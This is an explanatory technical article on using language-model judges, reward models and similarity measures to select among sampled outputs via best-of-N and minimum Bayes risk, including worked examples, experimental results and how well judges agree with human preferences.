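# Using language models as judges to select among candidate outputs: methods, costs and reliability

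## Background: choosing one answer from several

A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a decoding procedure picks one. Always picking the most probable token gives the same output every time, called the *greedy answer*. Picking tokens at random according to their probabilities gives a different answer on almost every run, so a developer can run the same prompt through the model several times and return only the answer that looks best. A second language model, which researchers call a *judge*, can make the choice. The technique improves answers without retraining the model that wrote them.

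The model that writes the answers is the *generator*, and each of its N answers to one prompt is a *candidate*. Choosing between candidates requires a *utility function*, a rule that gives each candidate a number, either on its own or by comparison with another text, so that the candidates can be ranked. A judge is one kind of utility function, and some other kinds are far simpler.

### Why sample more than once

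Sampling several answers often produces a good one even when the greedy answer is bad. *ScaleDiag* (2026) measured this for models that locate the right point to click on a computer screen. Across four models, always choosing the best of eight samples beat taking the greedy answer by 5.1 to 11.0 percentage points. But when the greedy answer was wrong and at least one sample was right, the correct point often appeared only once or twice among the eight.

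Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, drew 16 responses to each of 150 competition-mathematics questions from three open reasoning models. The most frequent answer was right 78.4% of the time, and at least one of the 16 responses was right 87.7% of the time. A perfect selector could therefore have gained about nine points over choosing the most frequent answer. The gain was limited because, when the most frequent answer was wrong, the sample contained the right one only 43% of the time.

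Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, distinguish coverage from selection. *Coverage* is the fraction of problems on which at least one sample is correct, and it keeps rising with more samples. If each independent attempt at a problem succeeds with probability 0.1, the chance that at least one of 16 succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%. *Selection* means returning one answer without knowing which attempt succeeded. In a few domains, an outside check can select the answer, such as a test suite for code or a proof assistant for mathematics, but most prompts have no such check. According to *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026), extra candidates raise final accuracy only if they are diverse enough and the selector is reliable.

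A selector only has to rank the candidates for one prompt, so adding two points to every score for that prompt changes nothing. A signal that only separates easy questions from hard ones can therefore look informative but be useless for selection. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) gives a clear example, using Qwen2.5-7B, a small older model, on the 198 graduate-level science questions of the GPQA Diamond benchmark. The signal was the model's confidence in its chosen option letter, measured as the gap in log-probability between that letter and the next best one. Pooled over all questions, a very large gap was 5.9 percentage points more common among correct samples than among incorrect ones. Among samples for the same question, the difference was −1.4 points, with an interval that included zero.

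### Two selection rules

A *reference-free* utility function scores a candidate without any other answer to compare it with. The selection rule that goes with it is *best-of-N*, which returns the candidate with the highest score:

best-of-N: return the yᵢ that maximises u(yᵢ)

A *reference-based* utility function scores a candidate against a reference, meaning an answer that someone takes to be good. Wu, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Better Instruction-Following Through Minimum Bayes Risk*, point to earlier findings that language-model judges, GPT-4 included, did markedly worse without a human-written reference. When a user has just typed a question, of course, no such reference exists. *Minimum Bayes risk* (MBR) selection gets round this by using the other candidates as *pseudo-references*. It scores every candidate against each of them and returns the one with the highest average:

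MBR: return the yᵢ that maximises (1/N) Σⱼ u(yᵢ, yⱼ)

Averaging a candidate's utility over the model's own guesses is useful because it estimates the candidate's expected utility. Suppose that the ideal answer y\* is unknown, and that the generator's probabilities p(y\*|x) for a prompt x are the best available description of what it might be. The sensible choice is then the candidate y with the highest *expected* utility, the sum over all possible texts of p(y\*|x) · u(y, y\*). There are far too many possible texts to compute this sum, but averaging u(y, y\*) over texts sampled from the model gives a Monte Carlo estimate of it. A text with probability 0.3 makes up about 30% of a large sample, so it gets about 30% of the weight in the average without anyone having to calculate its probability. In *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, Eikema and Aziz (2020) write that the model "fills in" the references.

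Duplicates have to stay in the list of pseudo-references because how often a text appears reflects its probability. A small N makes the estimate noisy. Sampling at a low temperature shifts probability towards the most likely tokens, so the average describes that sharpened distribution and not the model's original one. The pseudo-references can also be a different set from the candidates. Bertsch, Xie and colleagues (2023) note in *It's MBR All the Way Down* that a broad set of pseudo-references estimates the expectation better, while the candidates are better drawn from a narrow set of good texts. Counting each candidate as its own pseudo-reference does not change the ranking when every text scores the same against itself, as it does with word overlap.

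### From speech recognition to majority voting

The rule and its name come from statistical decision theory, where "risk" means expected loss. Minimising expected loss is equivalent to maximising expected utility, because loss is utility with the sign reversed. Papers on language usually cite Bickel and Doksum's 1977 statistics textbook for the rule.

Speech recognition researchers took up the idea because recognisers returned the most probable whole sentence, while their users measured errors by the word. Stolcke, Konig and Weintraub (1997), in *Explicit Word Error Minimization in N-best List Rescoring*, instead computed the expected word error of each transcript on a list of likely ones and chose the transcript with the lowest. Kumar and Byrne (2004), in *Minimum Bayes-Risk Decoding for Statistical Machine Translation*, applied this rule, minimum Bayes risk (MBR), to translation. Tromble,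 Kumar and colleagues (2008), in *Lattice Minimum Bayes-Risk Decoding for Statistical Machine Translation*, give a toy example in which letters stand for words. The most probable string is "abde", but MBR selects "bcde" because "bcde" shares more sequences with another likely string, "bcda".

The rule found new use in neural translation because the most probable translation can be plainly bad. Earlier work had found that it was often the empty string. When Eikema and Aziz drew 1,000 samples per sentence, the empty string appeared about once, if at all. If the other 999 samples all differ from one another, the empty string is as frequent as any of them, but comparing the samples still singles it out, because it has nothing in common with the rest and so gets a very low average score.

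Majority voting, known as *self-consistency* in the literature on language models, is MBR with a utility u(y, y′) that is 1 if two candidates end in the same final answer and 0 otherwise. A candidate's average utility is then the share of samples that end in its final answer. With five samples that end in 9, 9, 9, 83 and 83, each candidate ending in 9 scores 3/5 and each ending in 83 scores 2/5, so MBR returns 9. Bertsch and colleagues prove the equivalence in general.

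Exact match works for a number or an option letter, but it fails on free text, where samples seldom repeat. Eikema and Aziz sampled 1,000 translations of each test sentence from outside the training data and found that all 1,000 were different for between 41.5% and 87.3% of sentences, depending on the language pair. For those sentences, exact match would give every candidate the same score of 1/1000, so free text needs a utility that gives partial credit.

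### What each utility function takes into account

Wu and colleagues compared four kinds of utility for MBR selection. *ROUGE*, a measure from summarisation research, counts shared words. Its simplest version, ROUGE-1, is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both texts. *BERTScore* compares meanings instead of exact words, so "car" can match "automobile". A neural network turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) that depends on its context, and the score reflects how closely the tokens of the two texts match. A *dense embedding* turns a whole text into one vector, which loses much of the detail, and the utility is the similarity of the two texts' vectors.

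None of these three normally takes the prompt as an input, so two answers that both ignore the question can score very well against each other.

A judge is a language model that someone has prompted or trained to assess answers, and its input includes the prompt. The one that Wu and colleagues mainly used, Prometheus-2-7B, takes the prompt, a scoring rubric, a candidate and a reference, and returns a written explanation followed by a score from 1 to 5. Leaving out the reference turns it into a reference-free judge, so one model can serve both selection rules. A *pointwise score* is a rating of one candidate without the others in view, and a *pairwise comparison* is a verdict on which of two candidates is better. In MBR with a judge, the judge rates one candidate and uses a second only as the reference, so the result is neither a pointwise score nor a pairwise comparison.

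A *reward model* also takes a prompt and an answer, and it returns one continuous number with no written reasoning. Developers train it on preferences, usually records of which of two answers people liked better. They usually use it for best-of-N selection. It can also weight a vote, so that an answer from a highly rated candidate counts for more, as Fernandez Astudillo, Sultan and colleagues (2025) describe in *Optimal Policy Minimum Bayesian Risk*.

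| Utility function | Inputs | Basis of the score | Usual rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | two final answers | identity | MBR (majority voting) |
| ROUGE | two texts | shared words | MBR |
| BERTScore | two texts | similarity of token vectors | MBR |
| Dense embedding | two texts | similarity of one vector per text | MBR |
| Judge | prompt, candidate, reference if wanted | assessment in words, then a score or verdict | either |
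| Reward model | prompt, candidate | learned preference | best-of-N |

### A worked example

Take the prompt "How long do hard-boiled eggs keep in the fridge?" The usual food-safety advice is one week. The generator returns three candidates:

- A: "They keep for one week."
- B: "They keep for about one week in the fridge."
- C: "They keep for three weeks in the fridge if unpeeled."

Suppose a judge rates each candidate on its own from 1 to 5 and gives C the top mark because the condition about peeling makes it look more careful. These pointwise scores are invented. The other numbers are real ROUGE-1 values, calculated with "week" and "weeks" as different words. A has five words, B has nine, and all five of A's words are in B, so their utility is 2 × 5 / (5 + 9) = 0.71.

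| Candidate | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average | Judge's pointwise score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 3 |
| B | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.63 | **0.78** | 4 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.68 | **5** |

Best-of-N returns C, which is wrong. MBR returns B, which is right, but the table gives little reason to trust ROUGE. B and C give different answers to the user's only question, yet they score 0.63 against each other because both contain "they keep for" and "in the fridge". This overlap with a wrong answer is part of why B wins. Exact match on the final answer would ignore the shared wording. A and B would then tie on 2/3, C would get 1/3, and the system would need a way to break the tie.

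Now change "about one week" in B to "about three weeks". The same arithmetic still returns B, and this time the answer is wrong.

### When the consensus is the wrong answer

Consensus methods such as MBR favour candidates that resemble the generator's typical output. This helps when correct answers agree and mistakes vary, but when one particular mistake is more common than the correct answer, drawing more samples makes the selection less accurate. For example, if a model gives the same wrong answer 50% of the time and the right answer 30% of the time, a single sample has a 30% chance of being right, but a vote over hundreds of samples is almost never right.

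On GPQA Diamond, Bahuguna found that voting over 64 samples lowered expected accuracy, relative to a single sample, on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because a minority of questions gained a lot. Both are small models from 2024, and most of the questions were too hard for them (Llama started close to chance), so these rates should not be assumed to hold for stronger generators. However, voting can still fail for stronger generators when correct answers are in the minority. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) sorted prompts by whether correct answers were the majority of the samples. Where they were, on the arithmetic puzzle Countdown, voting picked a correct answer 99.1% of the time and a trained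 verifier did so 99.5% of the time. The verifier's advantage came almost entirely from prompts where correct answers were in the minority, and over all Countdown prompts with both correct and incorrect samples, it cut the selection error from 24.7% to 3.1%.

One possible remedy is to take votes from different models, since they are thought less likely to make the same mistakes. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), several independently trained models each give one answer, and the most common answer is selected.

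Open-ended prompts pose a different problem, because several kinds of answer can be good. *Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Eikema, Rutkiewicz and Giulianelli, 2025) gives the example of a customer whose router keeps dropping its connection. The prompt asks for either repair steps or an email requesting a replacement, but not both. MBR with a standard similarity measure picked a candidate that mixed some steps with a line for an email. This candidate resembled both groups of answers, but it was the only one that broke the instruction. On candidate sets built to vary in emotion, format or conversational purpose, the candidate MBR chose with BERTScore was the best representative of its own kind in only 36.3% of cases.

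Flaws in the utility function also affect which output is selected. Bertsch and colleagues collect examples from translation. Selection with BLEU, a word-overlap measure, favours short sentences, and selection with COMET, a trained metric, leads to more wrong names and numbers because COMET is not sensitive to them.

Best-of-N doesn't require the candidates to agree, so it can return a correct answer that appeared only once in sixteen tries. It can also return a bad answer that the scorer rates too highly, because the other candidates can't outweigh the error. According to Fernandez Astudillo and colleagues, which rule does better depends on how good the generator is relative to the reward model.

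## Choosing the scorer: judges, word overlap, embeddings and reward models

Wu and colleagues compared a judge, word overlap, embeddings and a reward model on the same benchmark with the same generators. MBR selection worked clearly better with the judge than with word overlap or embeddings, while the reward model did about as well as the judge. The generators date from 2023 and 2024, and another language model graded almost all the results.

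### The experiment

The generators were five chat models from Meta: Llama-2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and Llama-3 with 8 and 70 billion. Wu and colleagues sampled 30 candidates per prompt at temperature 0.3, a low setting that tends to produce similar candidates. The main judge was Prometheus-2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in grading. It applied one general rubric to all prompts, where 1 meant completely unhelpful and incorrect, 3 meant mostly helpful with minor flaws, and 5 meant completely accurate, with depth and creativity.

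Two benchmarks measured the quality of the selected answers. AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 single-turn prompts, and GPT-4o compared each answer with one written by GPT-4. Wu and colleagues report the resulting win rate with a correction for answer length. MT-Bench has 80 two-turn conversations, and GPT-4o rated the answers from 1 to 10, with no correction for length.

The table shows the average change from the greedy answer across the five generators. Its two controls are beam search, which looks for the most probable whole answer, and a rule that always picks the longest candidate.

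| Method | AlpacaEval 2.0 (percentage points) | MT-Bench (points out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, MBR | +3.62 | +0.28 |
| Judge, best-of-N | +1.74 | +0.13 |
| BERTScore, MBR | +1.50 | +0.08 |
| ROUGE-1, MBR | +1.33 | +0.11 |
| SFR embedder, MBR | −1.42 | +0.03 |
| Beam search | −0.50 | −0.09 |
| Longest candidate | −3.51 | −0.04 |

A gain of 3.62 points is substantial, since moving from Llama-2-7B to Llama-2-13B added 4.6 points when both used greedy decoding. Llama-2-13B with judge MBR reached a win rate of 23.4%, slightly above the 22.8% of Llama-2-70B with greedy decoding. The gain from judge MBR was about as large for the two 70-billion-parameter generators as for the small ones, so a judge could improve the output of a model ten times its size.

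Wu and colleagues varied the number of candidates and the temperature for one generator, Llama-2-70B. The win rate levelled off at around 20 candidates. Raising the temperature helped at first because the candidates became more varied, but at temperatures above 1.0 the win rate dropped quickly as the candidates got worse. The main experiment's temperature of 0.3 was therefore probably too low for selection to help as much as it could.

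The gains were largest on writing tasks, such as technical writing, recommendations and creative writing, and smaller on mathematics and coding. Wu and colleagues suggest that a reasoning problem may have few correct candidates to choose from, and that the judge may fail to recognise them. Separating these explanations would require knowing how often a correct candidate was available. The estimates for some categories are rough, since only 3.2% of the AlpacaEval prompts, or about 26, were mathematical.

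### Why pseudo-references might help a judge

Prometheus gained about twice as much when it scored candidates against pseudo-references as when it scored them alone. Wu and colleagues suggest this may be because judging is easier with a reference to compare against, or because averaging smooths out errors. Best-of-N uses one score per candidate, whereas MBR averages thirty, so a single bad score has less effect.

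They repeated the MT-Bench comparison with five more judges. The JudgeLM models, like Prometheus, are specialised graders, while the Llama-3 judges are ordinary chat models given a grading prompt.

| Judge | Best-of-N gain | MBR gain | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus-2-7B | +0.13 | +0.28 | 0.15 |
| Prometheus-2-8x7B | +0.24 | +0.39 | 0.15 |
| JudgeLM-7b | −0.01 | +0.22 | 0.23 |
| JudgeLM-33b | +0.01 | +0.31 | 0.30 |
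| Llama-3-8B | +0.10 | +0.28 | 0.18 |
| Llama-3-70B | +0.06 | +0.41 | 0.35 |

MBR beat best-of-N for every combination of judge and generator, 30 in all. These comparisons are far from independent, because they all use the same 80 conversations and the same grader, but the advantage was clearly not specific to Prometheus.

The table gives some support to the first explanation. The difference stayed the same for the larger Prometheus and grew for the larger JudgeLM and Llama-3. If averaging only removed random errors, larger judges should have benefited less from it, because they presumably make fewer errors. Perhaps larger judges make better use of a reference. This evidence is weak, though, because the larger judges weren't reliably better without references. Llama-3-70B, for example, gained less than Llama-3-8B.

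A more basic problem is that switching from best-of-N to MBR adds references and also raises the number of scores per candidate from one to 30. Having the judge score each candidate 30 times without a reference and averaging the results would help separate the two effects, but Wu and colleagues report no such test.

In *Unveiling the Power of Source*, Lyu, Kamigaito and colleagues (2025) scored candidate translations with a reference-free metric, which compares each one with the source sentence. They then averaged the metric over the source sentence and 16 paraphrases of it. For a well-resourced English–German system, selecting by the score against the original source alone raised XCOMET, a separate trained metric used for grading, from 84.9 to 86.5. Averaging raised it only slightly further, to 86.7. Averaging might help a language-model judge more, since a judge can give the same answer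 different scores on different runs.

Averaging also makes ties much rarer. With 30 candidates and only five possible scores, at least six candidates must share a score, and a lenient judge may give the top score to many more. Best-of-N then chooses arbitrarily among those tied for the top score. An average of 30 such scores can take 121 different values.

The remaining possibility is that much of the extra gain comes from consensus, which alone gave ROUGE a gain of 1.33 points on AlpacaEval. Adding that to the judge's best-of-N gain of 1.74 gives 3.07, not far from the 3.62 of judge MBR. On MT-Bench, the same sum is 0.24, compared with 0.28 for judge MBR. Gains from different selectors don't have to add up in this way, but the figures are consistent with judge MBR combining an assessment of each answer with a kind of vote. The instructions to the Llama-3 judges falsely described the pseudo-reference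 as the best possible answer from a human expert and said that a good answer should share its content and style, so a judge that followed them was partly measuring similarity, as ROUGE does.

Pseudo-references do not always help. In translation experiments by Lyu and colleagues, a reference-free metric beat MBR with a reference-based metric when the translation system was weak. When the system had little training data, selecting with the reference-free metric scored 65.6 on XCOMET for English–German, and MBR scored 63.8. With TowerInstruct-13B, a language model specialised in translation, the two methods were nearly level, at 88.8 and 89.2 for English–German and 90.6 and 90.4 for Chinese–English. Lyu and colleagues think MBR caught up because the stronger model's candidates were better references. This fits the first explanation given by Wu and colleagues, but adds the condition that the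 candidates must be good enough to provide useful information.

### Other embedders and a reward model

The poor result for embeddings in the main experiment comes from one embedder, SFR. Wu and colleagues suspect that embedders miss the small differences between similar answers because they learn to tell passages apart at a high level. SFR also tended to select longer answers. AlpacaEval removes any benefit from length and MT-Bench doesn't, which may be why selecting with SFR lowered scores on AlpacaEval but left them roughly unchanged on MT-Bench.

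They also tried two other embedders and two other versions of ROUGE on AlpacaEval, with Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-70B as generators. ROUGE-2 counts shared word pairs, and ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share.

| Method | Average gain over greedy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Judge (Prometheus-2-7B), MBR | +3.35 |
| ROUGE-2, MBR | +2.00 |
| ROUGE-1, MBR | +1.85 |
| Nomic embedder, MBR | +1.60 |
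| ROUGE-L, MBR | +1.50 |
| NVEmbed embedder, MBR | −0.50 |
| SFR embedder, MBR | −1.45 |

Nomic did about as well as word overlap, so embeddings are not always a poor choice. But all three embedders ranked highly on a standard leaderboard for embedding models, so a developer could not have used it to predict which one would work. A newer embedder may do better. *Mitigating Judgment Preference Bias in Large Language Models through Group-Based Polling* (2025) reports that selection by embedding consistency, including with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, was substantially more accurate than random choice and agreed with human judgements more than 60% of the time.

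Selecting by word overlap with ROUGE-1 gained only slightly more than a baseline with no selection. On these two generators, Wu and colleagues also drew a single answer while restricting each step to the most probable tokens that together held half of the probability. At temperature 0.3, this gained 1.50 points over greedy decoding. ROUGE-1, which needs 30 candidates, gained 1.85, while the judge gained 3.35.

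The reward model was a much stronger alternative. Wu and colleagues used Starling-RM-7B for best-of-N selection on MT-Bench, where it gained 0.34 points on average, against 0.28 for MBR with Prometheus-2-7B, and was ahead on three of the five generators. The difference is small, and there is no AlpacaEval result to confirm it, but the reward model needed only one score per candidate and no pseudo-references.

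Wu and colleagues suggest two reasons. Starling and Prometheus have similar overall results on RewardBench, a test of how well models identify the better of two answers, but Starling is much better on the chat portion, which is closest to MT-Bench. Starling also returns a continuous score, so it can separate candidates that Prometheus would score equally on its whole-number scale. If the continuous score explains the difference, then part of the judge's weakness in best-of-N comes from its five-point scale rather than from how well it evaluates the answers.

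Larger judges did outperform the reward model. MBR gained 0.39 with Prometheus-2-8x7B and 0.41 with Llama-3-70B. But this experiment gives no reason to prefer a judge over a reward model of similar size. Wu and colleagues propose combining the two approaches in a reward model that accepts a reference. Fernandez Astudillo and colleagues come close to that by building a reward model into MBR's similarity score.

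### One judge grading another

GPT-4o's scores are the only measure of all the gains above. If Prometheus and GPT-4o both overrate confident or elaborate answers, Prometheus would select them and GPT-4o would score them highly, so the benchmark would show an improvement that a human reader might not notice. This is a realistic worry because Wu and colleagues chose Prometheus partly for its strong correlation with GPT-4, an earlier model from the same company as GPT-4o.

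*Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag, 2024) tested this problem directly in translation. The study sampled 128 translations per sentence from Gemini 1.0 Pro, selected among them with many metrics, and then graded each selection with all the metrics, including those not used to make it. MBR with MetricX, a trained metric that predicts an error score, cut that score from 1.58 for greedy output to 0.66. It also raised the score on XCOMET, from a different family of trained metrics, from 82.3 to 85.5. A gain on a second metric like this would usually count as independent confirmation.

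But when human raters marked errors in translations of 400 passages for each of six language pairs, selection with a single metric did no better than greedy output. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that MBR may favour translations that are fluent but inaccurate. Selection did produce significantly better translations than greedy output (p < 0.001) when it averaged the candidates' ranks across a varied set of metrics. The paper also cites earlier studies in which human raters preferred MBR output. The safest reading is that agreement between two trained metrics doesn't establish an improvement, though the improvement may be real.

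The choice of grader can also change which scorer looks best. In the same experiment, MBR with MetricX lowered chrF, a measure of character overlap, from 57.2 to 50.3, so grading only by overlap would suggest that selecting with trained metrics does harm. MBR with chrF raised chrF to 58.6 but barely changed XCOMET, and would look nearly useless to anyone who graded only with trained metrics.

Lyu and colleagues tried to limit the problem by choosing graders trained on a different kind of human rating than the metrics used for selection. This is sensible, but the graders and metrics could still share errors. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), a test of marketing ideas, found that changing the judge often changed the ranking of the models. It recommends using several judges from different vendors and periodically checking them against people.

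Wu and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence that their gains are real. First, their judges did not agree closely with GPT-4o. They had GPT-4o score 30 candidates per prompt from Llama-3-8B and compared its ranking with each judge's MBR ranking. The average rank correlation was between 0.05 and 0.14, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. They conclude that the judges are unlikely to be overly biased towards GPT-4o.

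However, a weak correlation has a larger effect when the judge selects the best of 30 candidates. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the top candidate scores about 2.04 standard deviations above the judge's average score. With a correlation of 0.12, about the value for Prometheus-2-7B, GPT-4o should rate that candidate about 0.12 × 2.04 = 0.24 standard deviations above average. That is enough for a visible benchmark gain, whether the correlation comes from real quality or from a shared bias.

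The other evidence comes from four volunteers, who compared pairs of answers that Llama-2-70B gave to AlpacaEval prompts. The answers were shown in random order, and the volunteers could call a draw. There were 60 pairs per comparison.

| Comparison | Wins | Draws | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge MBR against greedy | 18 (30.0%) | 32 (53.3%) | 10 (16.7%) |
| Judge best-of-N against greedy | 13 (21.7%) | 36 (60.0%) | 11 (18.3%) |

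A *sign test* calculates how often a split at least this uneven would occur if the volunteers had no real preference between the methods. It leaves out the draws and treats each remaining pair as a fair coin toss. The chance of 18 or more heads in 28 tosses is about 0.092. Counting equally uneven results in the other direction doubles this to 0.185, or almost one study in five. For best-of-N, the same calculation on 13 wins and 11 losses gives 0.84.

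The check therefore favors judge MBR but can neither confirm nor refute a benefit. The volunteers preferred judge MBR in 64% of the pairs that were not draws, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 44% to 81%, which covers anything from a slight disadvantage to a very large benefit. A study with the same share of draws would need about 200 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 64% preference.

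The human study's 28 decisive pairs, all from one generator, are too few to rule out that the judge selected answers that score well but are actually worse, although Wu and colleagues write that the study does so. The volunteers also never compared judge MBR directly with best-of-N, and they saw no answers selected by ROUGE, an embedder or the reward model. The ranking of the scorers therefore depends entirely on GPT-4o.

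### Evidence from newer models

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the full comparison of these scorers with current generators and judges. One likely reason is the computation required, since MBR compares every candidate with every other. Eikema and colleagues call querying a judge during selection computationally prohibitive, and *Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk* (Daheim, Meister and colleagues, 2025) gives judges as its example of a computationally demanding utility function. Both groups used measures that need less computation.

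The best recent evidence on judges covers only best-of-N. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) used two newer judges, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B, to select answers to 200 medical and 200 scientific questions. The generators were small models from 2024, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.1-8B. The selected answer beat a single sampled answer in all 32 combinations of judge, generator, subject and number of candidates. The average gain rose from 7.8 points out of 100 with four candidates to 17.2 with 40, so it did not level off at around 20 candidates as it had for Wu and colleagues.

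These gains are probably larger than ordinary use would bring. For each question, the judge had a rubric listing what a good answer should contain, and the grader, GPT-OSS-120B, scored the answers with the same rubric. Ordinary prompts come without a rubric, and no human checked the results. Even so, the results show that a reference-free judge can be a strong selector when it has a rubric, which the best-of-N results of Wu and colleagues would not have suggested. The judges also gave scores from 0 to 100, which should have left fewer ties than a five-point scale.

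On reasoning problems with a definite final answer, judges look weaker. *LLMs as a Jury* reports that a model scoring its own candidates was the worst selector tested. It captured almost none of the improvement available beyond majority voting, and did worse than voting on the OlympiadBench problems. Agreement between different models was the best selector on every benchmark and also beat trained verifiers. Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern on MT-Bench when Llama-3-70B judged its own candidates. Scoring each answer on its own (best-of-N) gained only 0.06 points, while comparing the answers with one another (MBR) gained 0.23.

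Similarity measures may have some room for improvement. Eikema and colleagues tested a simple change to BERTScore on answers from OLMo 2 13B, an open model. They replaced any similarity between two candidates that fell below a threshold with zero or a small constant, so that an answer in one format would no longer gain from a slight similarity to answers in another. On the first turn of MT-Bench, this raised the win rate against GPT-4o's answers from 76.3% to 90.0%, or 11 more prompts out of 80. On the second turn and on AlpacaEval, the win rate fell slightly.

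Prometheus graded the answers in that experiment, and the absolute numbers are hard to believe because a 13-billion-parameter model is unlikely to write better answers than GPT-4o nine times out of ten. A more plausible explanation is that the grader was biased, perhaps towards longer or more elaborate answers. Eikema and colleagues warn of such biases.

Recent comparisons for translation cover only trained metrics and leave out general-purpose judges. The newest work on summarisation combines the candidates instead of selecting one. *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and Günnemann, 2026) converts each sampled summary into a set of facts, such as "Paris is the capital of France", and keeps the facts that appear in at least half of the samples. For translation, it averages the samples' embeddings. These combined results scored better than beam search,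 but another step would be needed to turn the list of facts or the vector into usable text.

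## How far judges agree with human preferences

The gains in the previous section rest almost entirely on GPT-4o's grades, so their value depends on how well such grades match human opinion. On everyday chat prompts, strong judges agree with people about as often as people agree with one another. On other tasks, agreement ranges from nearly perfect to none.

### Measures of agreement

Testing a judge requires *reference labels*, the verdicts or scores that researchers treat as correct. They may come from people, a program that checks the answer, or other language models. *IF-RewardBench* (2026), a test of judges on instruction following, warns that many benchmarks took their labels from judges or scripts without a human check.

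The simplest measure is *raw agreement*, the share of items on which the judge's verdict matches the label. In an invented example, a person and a judge compare the same 100 pairs of answers, and either may call a tie.

| | Judge: A better | Judge: tie | Judge: B better | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person: A better | 30 | 5 | 5 | 40 |
| Person: tie | 8 | 4 | 8 | 20 |
| Person: B better | 5 | 5 | 30 | 40 |
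| Total | 43 | 14 | 43 | 100 |

The judge and the person agree on 30 + 4 + 30 = 64 of the 100 pairs, so raw agreement is 64%. Many papers leave out ties, which changes the figure for the same judge. Dropping every pair that either called a tie leaves 70 pairs, and the two agree on 60 of those, or 86%. Some papers drop only the pairs that the person called a tie. In that case the two agree on 60 of 80 pairs, or 75%.

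*Cohen's kappa* (κ) corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if both raters gave verdicts at random but kept their overall rates for each verdict. In the table, the person prefers A on 40% of pairs and the judge on 43%, so both would pick A by chance on 0.40 × 0.43 = 17.2% of pairs. The rates for B are the same, which adds another 17.2%, and ties add 0.20 × 0.14 = 2.8%, so pₑ is 0.372. Kappa is then (0.64 − 0.372) / (1 − 0.372) = 0.43, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

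Kappa is uninformative when all the correct labels are the same. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) describes a case from RewardBench, whose standard loading script for judges always puts the better answer first. Every correct label is then "A", so observed and expected agreement are equal and κ is 0 for any judge, however accurate. With the order shuffled, κ ranged from 0.62 to 0.90 across the judges tested.

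For scores, researchers often report *Spearman's rank correlation* (ρ), which compares only the judge's and the person's rankings of the items. It is −1 if one ranking is the reverse of the other.

### Why agreement between people is the yardstick

People often disagree about which of two answers is better, so a judge can't agree with all of them. A judge that agrees with people 65% of the time does poorly if people agree with one another 95% of the time, but about as well as can be expected if they agree with one another only 65% of the time.

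A judge can agree with people more often than they agree with each other, even if it detects nothing they miss, because it only has to pick the answer most people prefer. Suppose 80% of people prefer answer A. Two people chosen at random then agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68), while a judge that picks A agrees with a random person 80% of the time.

The rate of agreement between humans also depends on who is compared with whom. One person usually agrees more with the average of a group than with another individual, because averaging removes some of the noise in individual judgments.

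### The MT-Bench study

The claim that judges match people goes back to Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They collected answers to the 80 MT-Bench questions from six models, ranging from the weak LLaMA-13B to GPT-4. 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared pairs of answers and cast about 3,000 votes. GPT-4 judged every pair twice, once in each order, and a verdict that changed with the order counted as a tie.

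The table gives agreement on the first turn of the conversations.

| | Ties counted | Ties left out |
|---|---|---|
| Two random verdicts | 33% | 50% |
| GPT-4 and a person | 66% | 85% |
| Two people | 63% | 81% |

On the second turn, GPT-4's figures stayed the same while the human figures rose to 67% and 82%, so GPT-4 did about as well as people. The widely quoted figure of over 80% excludes about a third of the votes, in which at least one side had called a tie.

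Leaving out ties can make a weak judge seem more reliable than it is. Zheng and colleagues also compared judges with 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous models. Without ties, GPT-4 agreed with users 87% of the time, Claude-v1 84% and GPT-3.5 83%. With ties counted, the figures were 64%, 53% and 54%. The weaker judges more often changed their verdicts when the order of the answers changed, and the higher figures exclude those inconsistent verdicts.

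When a person's vote differed from GPT-4's, Zheng and colleagues showed that person GPT-4's explanation. People found the explanation reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. GPT-4 may have identified flaws that they had missed, or people may find a fluent explanation persuasive even when it is wrong.

### Preference and correctness in newer judges

Norman and colleagues repeated the comparison in March and April 2026 with 21 judges from nine providers. They used the human votes from MT-Bench, the labels from JudgeBench, which has 350 items labelled for objective correctness rather than taste, and 2,981 pairs from RewardBench. The table gives κ for seven of the judges.

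| Judge | MT-Bench (preference) | JudgeBench (correctness) | RewardBench (mixed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4.1 (2025) | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.4 (2026) | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | 0.49 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (2024) | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.77 |
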